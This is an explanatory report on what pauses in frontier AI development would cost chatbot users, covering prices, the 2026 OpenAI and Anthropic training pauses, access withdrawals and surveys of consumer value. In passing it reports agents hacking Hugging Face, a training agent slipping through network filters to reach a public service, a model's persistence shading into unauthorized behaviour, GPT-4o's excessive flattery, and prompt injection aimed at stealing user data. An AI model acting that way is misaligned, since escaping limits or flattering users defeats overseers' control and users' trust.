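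Some subscribers cost more to serve than others. GPT-5.5 was priced at about $30 per million output tokens in May, and Epoch AI's guess implies that OpenAI spent about $15 to produce them. At that rate, someone who got 44 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each would cost OpenAI about $20 a month, the full price of a subscription, before counting the cost of reading the questions. ChatGPT can send easy questions to cheaper models, so $20 can cover more answers than that. Light users' subscriptions probably cover the cost of serving them already, so a company under pressure from investors could keep the $20 price and lower the limits for heavy users.

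Open-weight models would also keep prices down. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, and Epoch AI thinks its developer sold it at close to cost. At that price, the same 44 answers a day would cost a little over $5 a month. Kimi K2.6 is weaker than GPT-5.5, but if OpenAI doubled its prices during a pause, many people with simple questions could switch. Open-weight models would have less effect on prices under a data center freeze, because the companies that host them would need chips from the same limited supply.

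## What have actual pauses and withdrawals meant for users?

OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced work in 2026, and ChatGPT kept running both times. At most, users waited longer for a new model. People have lost access to chatbots for other reasons, including privacy orders, a US export control order and a company's decision to retire a model. Access usually came back within weeks, but GPT-4o, whose loss caused the most protest, did not return to ChatGPT.

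### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By then it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It did so partly because its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and partly because of early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs continued.

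Work on customer-facing products continued throughout the pause, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026). The effect on Astra's launch is harder to judge because Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) was already reporting a delay on August 10. Users waited longer than OpenAI had planned, but GPT-6 Astra still came out on September 3, about two weeks after the company announced the pause.

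The second pause followed an accident on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1, but the public did not learn of the restart until October 23, when OpenAI described its new security measures, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

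OpenAI's pause on inference with tools evidently applied to its own research, though taken literally it could have disabled web search in ChatGPT, which uses tools. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes the company's research settings from those in which customers use released models. News reports on the pause described no loss of service or features in ChatGPT.

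OpenAI delayed one upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorized behavior. The model's behavior was reason enough to delay it, so the delay might have happened without any pause on training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later.

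Some customers met a more obvious limit between the two pauses, when OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Existing Pro subscribers kept their access. The limit came from heavy demand for a model that had already launched, and a pause on training could have helped by freeing chips.

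The new safeguards may affect users for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, and it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If that rule also applied to customers' conversations after the launch, the same chips could handle only about 83% as many tool-using requests (1 ÷ 1.2). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring, but subscribers could still face tighter limits if chips were scarce.

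*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, too, had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. The company still launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### Why short pauses say little about long ones

Companies prepare several models at once, so when training stops, they can keep testing and launching the ones that are nearly finished, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The first weeks of a permanent training ban might therefore look much the same to users as OpenAI's pause did. Users would notice a difference only when companies ran out of finished models to launch.

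Suppose a company launches a model every three months and needs six months to train and test each one. A two-week pause in training delays later launches by about two weeks, though extra staff or chips might make up some of that time. If training stops for a year, the company can launch the one or two models that have already finished training, but then has nothing new to launch until after the pause. Almost all of the effect on users comes after those launches, so it isn't simply 26 times the effect of a two-week pause.

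OpenAI also chose what to stop. It could continue small runs, keep working on its products and restart when it was satisfied. A law like the Sanders-Casar bill would give those decisions to a government department and might forbid the repairs that OpenAI continued to make. An 11-day stop also gave investors much less reason to worry than a pause of several years would.

The pauses also didn't show what happens when every company stops, because Google and other competitors could keep training. A customer tired of waiting for OpenAI could switch to a competitor's newer model, which wouldn't be possible under an industry-wide pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might release models on different schedules, because Anthropic had just said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards.

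The two pauses show that a company can stop a large part of its frontier training without interrupting its chatbot. This was already likely, given how chatbots work, but critics of a pause can no longer reasonably claim that any halt in training would shut down ChatGPT.

### What AI companies and their staff propose

Before OpenAI announced its first pause, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter. They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

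Nolan describes this as a request for the ability to slow down, with no mention of withdrawing products. If a government used such a mechanism to space out training runs, people would keep their current chatbots and wait longer for new ones. The mechanism doesn't exist yet, so its designers could still extend it to models already on sale. The signatories' employers would presumably resist that, because they earn their revenue from those models.

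Amodei returned to the subject in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Pacing means controlling the speed of development, which a company can do while selling everything it has already released. Shortly before the essay, Anthropic had said it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. The word "lawful" matters because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law, which exists partly to protect customers from such agreements. Government involvement could reduce that risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui.

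A more specific idea, according to press reports, is to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. AI does a growing share of AI development, so each model speeds up the next, and the wait would interrupt that process. A company that needs 120 days to build each model, and can't begin until the previous one is allowed to help, would finish about three models a year without a wait, two with a 60-day wait, and about 1.7 with a 90-day wait. In practice, researchers could use the older model during the wait, so the loss would be smaller.

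This wait does not have to delay customers' access to the new model. A company could offer it to the public on the first day and keep it from its own AI researchers until day 60 or 90. But if the wait is meant for finding dangerous behavior, the company might not want to release the model until it has finished looking. Users would then get each upgrade two or three months later, on top of any delay in building it.

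In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement would apply to new training, but it could also delay a large update to an existing model. OpenAI later proposed limits on how far future systems can exceed human abilities, as described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew.

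OpenAI did not specify where the limits would be set or how a company would pass the check. It wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model. If companies ran this check only before further development, a released model that failed could stay on sale. If they also ran it on models already in use, a failure might lead to new restrictions or withdrawal. OpenAI's emphasis on future systems suggests that the check would apply only before further development.

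Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good start but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Predictability would also help customers, who learned of the first two-week pause only afterwards. A business that knows the next model can't arrive before June can plan around the one it has.

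### If the best models stay inside the companies

A company can slow its releases without slowing its research by keeping its strongest models for its own staff. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this for future frontier models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

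Under an internal-only policy, users would keep their current chatbots but miss the best new models, and the gap between what AI companies' employees and everyone else can use would widen. A pause on training would limit that gap, because the companies would have no new models either.

An internal model could still affect the public product. Staff could use it to write better software for the app or to find faults in the public models. They could also distill it into a smaller model that is safe enough to sell, so users might keep getting upgrades, though weaker ones. But internal models also need chips. If researchers ran thousands of agents on a model nobody else could use, customers might face tighter usage limits.

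Anthropic has already tried an intermediate option. It offered Mythos to selected users earlier in 2026, then released Fable, a version with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards, for general use. Most people never had the unrestricted model but still benefited from its abilities. This works only if the company trusts its safeguards, and the employees worry that those safeguards may not be good enough for the next models.

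OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own tests and monitoring. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so a model could be approved for staff use and stay internal indefinitely. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

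The main objection to keeping models internal is safety. An agent that escapes from a research cluster can do harm even if the company hasn't released it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Public release also lets independent researchers find faults that the company missed. Users who want new models and safety advocates who distrust secret ones could therefore both oppose keeping models internal, though they would disagree about what to do instead.

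### When people did lose a chatbot

No pause law has ever taken a chatbot away, so the best evidence about sudden losses comes from other kinds of decisions.

| Period | What became unavailable | Whose decision | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 to April 28, 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI, after an Italian privacy order | The full service, with new privacy controls |
| From late January 2025 | DeepSeek's app in Italian app stores | DeepSeek, followed by an Italian privacy order | No quick return, but other companies offered the model |
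| February 15 to April 28, 2025 | New downloads of DeepSeek's app in South Korea | DeepSeek, on the privacy regulator's advice | Downloads, with changes to privacy practices |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | GPT-4o for paying users, within about a week |
| From February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Nothing in ordinary ChatGPT accounts |
| June 12 to July 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 worldwide | Anthropic, after a US export control order | The same model |

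Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for using personal data in training, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. A leak in March had also exposed some users' chat titles and subscribers' payment details. The Garante did not find that the model was too capable. OpenAI couldn't answer Italians' questions without processing their data, so it blocked ChatGPT in Italy and refunded subscribers.

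ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, offered a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age, but it did not introduce a new model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also used GPT-4, stayed available during the ban. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from people who were still using ChatGPT.

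When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this answer inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could at first keep using it. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so Italians could run a copy themselves or use one hosted by another company.

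DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator found shortcomings in how the company handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, though the regulator advised them not to enter personal information. Other governments, including those of Australia and Taiwan, banned DeepSeek only from official devices, so the general public could still use it.

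The case most like a recall of a frontier model came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to disable both models for everybody.

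The government's order covered foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic, but not Americans. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic would have had to know every user's citizenship. A rule that bans only some uses or customers can therefore take a chatbot from everyone if the company can't quickly separate them from the rest.

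People could still use Anthropic's other models in the Claude app. The company said that a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" should not be recalled over one narrow way around its safeguards. It understood that the method involved asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which it said other public models could also do. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Officials feared that hostile actors could misuse the models through such methods, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

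The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for these and future models. The Commerce Department kept the option to restore the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason to rely less on American AI. The EU's recall power would apply only in the European market.

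Users of Anthropic's Fable lost access to the model for 19 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long, though the company could ask for a hearing. In the same weeks as the Fable order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Unlike Fable's users, OpenAI's customers kept the models they were already using while they waited for a better one.

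### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Many users complained that the new model was colder and worse at creative writing, and some described GPT-4o as a friend. Altman promised within a day to bring it back for paying subscribers, and did so within about a week. He also promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired it for good.

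On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, together with GPT-4.1 and two smaller models. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to focus on the models most people used. Supporters campaigned under the slogan #keep4o, and more than 20,000 people signed a petition. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, though developers could at first still use GPT-4o through the company's API.

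The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% is several hundred thousand people.

GPT-4o also had faults that gave OpenAI reasons to move people to newer models. In April 2025 the company undid an update that had made the model flatter users excessively. Families later filed lawsuits alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. A model can be popular partly because of a trait its developer considers unsafe, and the developer then has a duty to fix the model even though users want to keep it as it is.

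### Would a pause keep old models available for longer?

A pause would probably keep the newest models available for longer. Companies usually retire a model after they have a better one, and a pause delays the replacement. GPT-4 stayed in ChatGPT for about 25 months and GPT-4o for about 21, and OpenAI removed both only after it had newer models. If a pause had kept OpenAI from finishing GPT-5, the company would have had no reason to remove its main model in August 2025.

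A pause would do less to keep a model available if it already had a successor. By February 2026 OpenAI had GPT-5.2, so a ban on new training that month would not have kept GPT-4o available. The company would still have had to maintain it for a small group of users. Old models with few users also use chips inefficiently because each batch contains fewer requests. Under a data center moratorium, with chips in short supply, OpenAI might have retired GPT-4o even sooner.

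If a strict pause barred repairs, a company that found a serious fault in an old model might have to withdraw it instead of fixing it.

A company can bring back a withdrawn model if it keeps the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions, but the promise doesn't require it to keep offering those models to customers. DeepSeek's users could turn to copies of its model on other computers, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's weights, so only OpenAI can bring that model back.

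## If only new models were stopped, what would users go without?

Users would go without more capable models, but companies could keep adding features to the chatbots they already run. If AI companies had paused for the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, ChatGPT's users would have noticed almost no difference before the pause ended. Users would probably have missed out on more during the same pause in 2026, because many of that year's improvements came from new models. Nobody knows how much those upgrades are worth, since the best survey on the subject measures what people would want in return for losing AI chatbots altogether, not for going without newer models.

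### Which improvements need training

Some improvements are product work that changes the app but not the model's weights. Others come from further training of an existing model, and only the rest need a new large training run.

| Kind of work | Examples | If only large training runs stop | If all further development of models stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product work | A file library, links for sharing chats, connections to email | Continues | Continues |
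| Post-training of an existing model | Clearer answers, fewer factual errors, skill with a new tool | Continues, unless the rule adds in the model's earlier training | Stops |
| Training a small new model | More accurate dictation | Continues | Stops |
| A new large training run | A new generation of models | Stops | Stops |

The last column assumes that "development" means creating or changing weights. If a regulator also counted work on the app as development, users would keep the chatbot exactly as it was when the pause began.

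Many features need more than one kind of work. Web search takes product work, but the model also has to recognize when to search and how to use the results. In March 2023, OpenAI described its first browsing tool as an experimental model that knew how to browse, so it had probably trained an existing model further. Memory can be simpler, because the app can store notes about a user and add them to the model's input. In June 2026, OpenAI doubled the memory capacity for paying users and made ChatGPT update its notes automatically, but it didn't say whether this took any training.

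A model's abilities also limit what product work can achieve. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, carries out long tasks across a user's files and apps. A company could build the connections and the progress display around an older model, but the display wouldn't help much if the model tended to lose track of the task after 20 steps.

### What ChatGPT users gained during the six months named in the letter

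The letter came out on March 22, 2023, so a six-month pause that began at once would have ended on September 22. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT list these main gains in that time:

| Date in 2023 | What users gained | Did it need a model more powerful than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|
| March 23 to May 12 | Web browsing and plugins from other companies, first for people on a waitlist and then for Plus subscribers | No; existing models, probably with some extra training |
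| May 3 | The option to turn off chat history and export data | No |
| May 24 | Links for sharing conversations | No |
| May 24 and July 25 | The iPhone app in more countries, then an Android app | No |
| July 6 | Code Interpreter for all Plus subscribers, which runs programs and analyzes files | No; an existing model, probably with some extra training |
| July 19 | Twice as many GPT-4 messages for Plus subscribers | No; enough chips to answer them |
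| July 20 to August 21 | Custom instructions that apply to every chat | No |
| August 3 | Suggested replies, and several file uploads at once | No |
| August 28 | ChatGPT Enterprise, with faster GPT-4 and longer inputs | No |
| September 11 | Menus in more languages | No |

None of these would have violated the pause. Even a ban on all training might have left most of them available, since OpenAI announced working versions of browsing and Code Interpreter the day after the letter. But under such a ban OpenAI could not have trained them further, and browsing needed some kind of further work. OpenAI switched it off on July 3 because it sometimes displayed the full text of a web page on request, and restored it on September 27.

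Two larger improvements arrived just after the six months. On September 25 OpenAI began letting subscribers talk to ChatGPT and show it pictures, and in October it added the image generator DALL·E 3. A pause would not necessarily have delayed the picture feature, because OpenAI had already demonstrated it when it launched GPT-4 in March. Speech models are usually far smaller than GPT-4, so work on voice could probably have continued.

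Users would have felt the effects of the pause later. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini and released the first versions that December. A pause might have delayed that release by several months, along with the pressure it put on OpenAI to improve. OpenAI's users would probably have lost less, since Sam Altman said in April that the company was not then training GPT-5.

### The same six months in 2026

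OpenAI's release notes have entries for 15 days between March 22 and September 22, 2023, and for 66 days in the same period of 2026. The later entries include far more product work and a stream of new models, which the 2023 list lacks. On March 22, 2026, ChatGPT's main models were GPT-5.3 Instant for quick answers and GPT-5.4 Thinking for harder questions. GPT-5.5 followed on April 23, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس* (2026), the Urdu version of the notes. GPT-5.6 came in the summer and GPT-6 Astra in September. Counting voice, image and dictation models, OpenAI introduced or updated a model about every two weeks.

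The table supposes that a ban began on March 22, 2026.

| What users gained by September 22 | With a ban on large runs only | With a ban on all further training |
|---|---|---|
| File library, scheduled tasks, ChatGPT in cars, restaurant bookings, flashcards | The same | The same |
| Health and personal finance dashboards in the US | The same, with answers from an older model | The same, with answers from an older model |
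| ChatGPT Work | Possible, but probably less reliable | Possible, but probably less reliable |
| Updates that made GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read and better at following complex requests | Similar updates to an existing model | No |
| Dictation with at least 10% fewer word errors in the main languages tested | Probably | No |
| New voice and image models | Depends on their training compute | Only if they had finished training |
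| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Only those past their large training run | Only those that had finished training |

The last row contains the biggest improvements and is also the least certain, because OpenAI doesn't say which of these models began with a new large training run and which came from further training of an older one. GPT-5.5 launched only a month into the period, so its large run, if it had one of its own, was almost certainly over by March 22, and a ban on large runs might not have stopped it. Astra was still more than five months from launch, so a ban could have stopped it, depending on when its pre-training ended.

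The effect on users of a six-month pause in 2026 could thus have ranged from one late launch to three missing models. In 2023 the range was much narrower, because OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and spent the next six months building things around it.

Some people would have welcomed a freeze, since OpenAI says it generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for only 90 days after releasing a successor. But new models can bring looser usage limits as well as lower prices. In August OpenAI announced that people on the free plan would get unlimited text chats, starting the week after GPT-5.6 Luna became their default model.

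There is a little evidence of how people respond to an upgrade. OpenAI reports that use of voice in ChatGPT nearly doubled after it introduced GPT-Live in July. The new model can listen and speak at the same time, which makes interruptions more natural. Some of the increase may be due to the file uploads and plugins that OpenAI also added to voice chats. Still, a near doubling within months suggests many people had found the old voice mode too awkward to use.

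### How a frozen model ages

A model that is no longer updated still works, but its knowledge becomes outdated. GPT-4's built-in knowledge mostly ended in September 2021, 18 months before its launch. If OpenAI had frozen it at launch for three years, that knowledge would have been four and a half years out of date by the end.

Web search fills much of this gap. When OpenAI brought back browsing in September 2023, it presented the change as the end of the 2021 limit. Search works best when the user asks about something obviously recent. A programmer who asks for help with a common software library may get code for an old version, because the model learned from thousands of examples of that version and doesn't search for a newer one. The company could have the app search more often, but answers would be slower.

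Attackers also have longer to study a model that doesn't change. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that jailbreaking a frontier model, or writing inputs that get around its safeguards, is still relatively easy. Attackers can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email so that a chatbot reading it will, for example, send them the user's private data. If the model is frozen, a trick that works today will keep working until the company adds a safeguard outside the model to block it.

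Companies can filter messages, limit what a chatbot may do without asking, or rewrite its standing instructions, all without changing the model. In June 2026 OpenAI offered all logged-in users Lockdown Mode, which reduces the risk of data theft by restricting live browsing, file downloads and some other features. But live browsing also helps make up for a model's outdated knowledge, so anyone who turns on Lockdown Mode loses some of that help. If a pause lasted for years and prompt injections became more common, more people would have to choose between safer data and more current answers.

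A freeze would help defenders somewhat too, because every new model brings faults that nobody has seen before. During a long pause, researchers could find and block the faults of a few familiar models. A frozen chatbot could become safer or more dangerous, depending on how many of its faults the company could fix without further training.

For the others, the company would have to retrain the model, remove the feature or leave the fault in place. In a mild case in 2023, users lost browsing for 12 weeks. Under a strict ban on training, a feature that needed a retrained model might not come back until the ban ended.

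The proposals differ on whether retraining would be legal:

| Text | Retraining a leading model to repair it |
|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Yes; it asked labs to make existing systems safer and more accurate |
| PauseAI's treaty | Doubtful without a guarantee of safety, because its ceiling on training could include fine-tuning |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Probably for removing dangerous capabilities; unclear for routine updates |
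| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, up to 10^22 FLOP without approval and up to 10^23 with it |
| Data center moratorium | Yes; it doesn't restrict training |
| EU, California and New York laws | Yes, though some changes bring new paperwork |

Sanders and Casar don't mention ordinary maintenance, such as teaching a model newer facts, in their summary. MIRI's draft is the most precise of these texts. It doesn't count prompting as training, so a company could change a model's instructions as often as it liked. It would allow about 41 billion tokens of further training for Llama 3.1 405B, which is only 0.3% of the number in the model's original training and far too few to thoroughly update what it knows. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations and other activities that its director considers safe. Evaluations don't repair a model, so a company that needed more training for a repair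 than the draft allows would have to rely on the director's judgment.

### What people would want in return for giving up AI

Most people pay nothing for their chatbot, so its price is a poor measure of its value to them. Economists instead try to measure consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for a sum picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Together, the answers show how the share of people who accept rises with the offer, though no single answer shows how much access is worth to that person.

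The researchers fitted a curve to these shares:

share who accept an offer of *p* dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

Here α and β are numbers chosen to match the answers as closely as possible. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of people who refuse, from $0 to $500, which in effect counts anyone who wants more than $500 as wanting exactly $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 months gives the yearly surplus:

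$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Yearly consumer surplus | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Collis and Brynjolfsson published an earlier version of the estimate in the Wall Street Journal in August 2025. They put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, based on 82 million users and $98 a month per user (quoted in the blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP*, 2025). They compared this with about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). The 2024 figure is less reliable than the later ones, because the paper gives $98 as the result of the July 2025 survey. A smaller survey in December 2024 had found a median of 52 cents.

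In March 2026, the median user would have given up every AI chatbot for a month for about $11. The mean was much higher, at $124.50, partly because 12% of respondents turned down even $500. Counted at $500 each, they would account for about $60 of the mean, or nearly half. How often people used AI was the best predictor of their answer. Regular users had a median value about $37 higher than those who rarely used it.

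Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may also answer differently when no money will change hands. They add that people could value a year of access to AI at more than 12 times a month of access. Someone can postpone a task for four weeks, but not a whole university course.

### Why this doesn't give the value of the next upgrade

The survey asked people to imagine losing all AI tools. Except for Stop AI's demands, the main proposals to pause AI wouldn't take those tools away. Even someone who lost one chatbot could usually switch to another, and the survey found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI tools. The $172 billion is closer to the yearly cost of abolishing chatbots than to the cost of keeping them at their current versions.

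What a pause takes away is a difference:

value of an upgrade = value of the chatbot with the new model − value with the old one

Suppose Ana would want $200 to give up her chatbot for a month, and $205 if it had the next model. The upgrade is worth $5 a month to her. Ben would give his up for nothing because it can't yet do the one job he needs, but he would want $80 if the next model could do it. In the survey, Ana would appear to have more at stake in AI, but Ben would lose 16 times as much from a pause on new models. For someone who preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5, the upgrade could have negative value.

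The mean monthly value rose by $26.50 between the surveys of July 2025 and March 2026, but better models may not have caused all of the increase. People also found new uses for AI in those eight months, and companies added features to their apps. If better models did cause all of it, they were worth about $37 billion a year to the 115 million users of March 2026.

The next survey gave the opposite result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Between March and July, the number of users grew but the value per user fell slightly, even though OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 during that time. GPT-5.5 may still have benefited users, because newcomers who rarely use AI can pull the average down while everyone else gains. Since the same method gives a large value for one set of upgrades and none for another, legislators can't use it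 to work out what users would lose in a pause.

A better survey would offer people money to keep their current model for a year while everyone else got new ones. It would still only measure what people expect from models they haven't tried.

### The medical and economic gains a pause might delay

The survey also leaves out benefits to anyone other than the user. If a researcher uses AI to find a drug, the amount they would accept to give up ChatGPT doesn't include the benefit to patients. Opponents of a pause consider these wider benefits the most important.

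ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He thinks banning it would be especially odd when politicians say they care about affordability. He calls AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks "speculative".

The tangible benefits, however, come from models that already exist, and most of the proposals would leave those in place. Companies could also find new medical uses for existing models. In April 2026 OpenAI launched a free version of ChatGPT that helps American clinicians search medical research and write documentation, and a ban on large training runs would not prevent such a product. Economic gains could also keep growing for a while. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that productivity gains from a new general-purpose technology often arrive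 well after people start using it. ITIF fears losing the benefits of future models, which are based on forecasts, as are the risks.

Supporters of a pause mostly accept that it would mean giving up some benefits. Roll Call reports that Casar was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and MIRI concedes in its draft that a halt "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". The draft's exemption for medical technology would help most with specialized systems, such as one that reads scans. It would help less if the next medical advance came from a general model that could read the literature, plan experiments and write the software to analyze them, because the halt is meant to prevent such models.

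The Future of Life Institute cites a more hopeful precedent from the 1970s, when scientists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. The institute says those rules led to "huge progress in biotechnology". The scientists' halt lasted less than a year and covered only certain experiments, so it is a better comparison for the six-month pause requested in 2023 than for a halt lasting decades.

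Many supporters reply mainly that the risk outweighs any benefit. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as Cappelletti reported.

This argument depends on whether a halt would prevent more deaths than it caused, which can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a halt delayed it by 20 years. The delay would lead to 120 million deaths, equal to about 1.5% of the people now alive. According to MIRI's draft, many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If they are right, a halt would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, as long as it removed more than about a seventh of that risk. If the chance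 is only 1%, even a halt that removed all of the risk would cause more deaths than it prevented. People who also count future generations would accept a halt even if the chance of extinction were much lower.

ITIF also argues that China would not stop, which calls the safety gains from an American ban into question. If the ban did not reduce the risks, Americans would give up the benefits without becoming safer. MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent that, while Sanders and Casar would start the American pause without waiting for a treaty.
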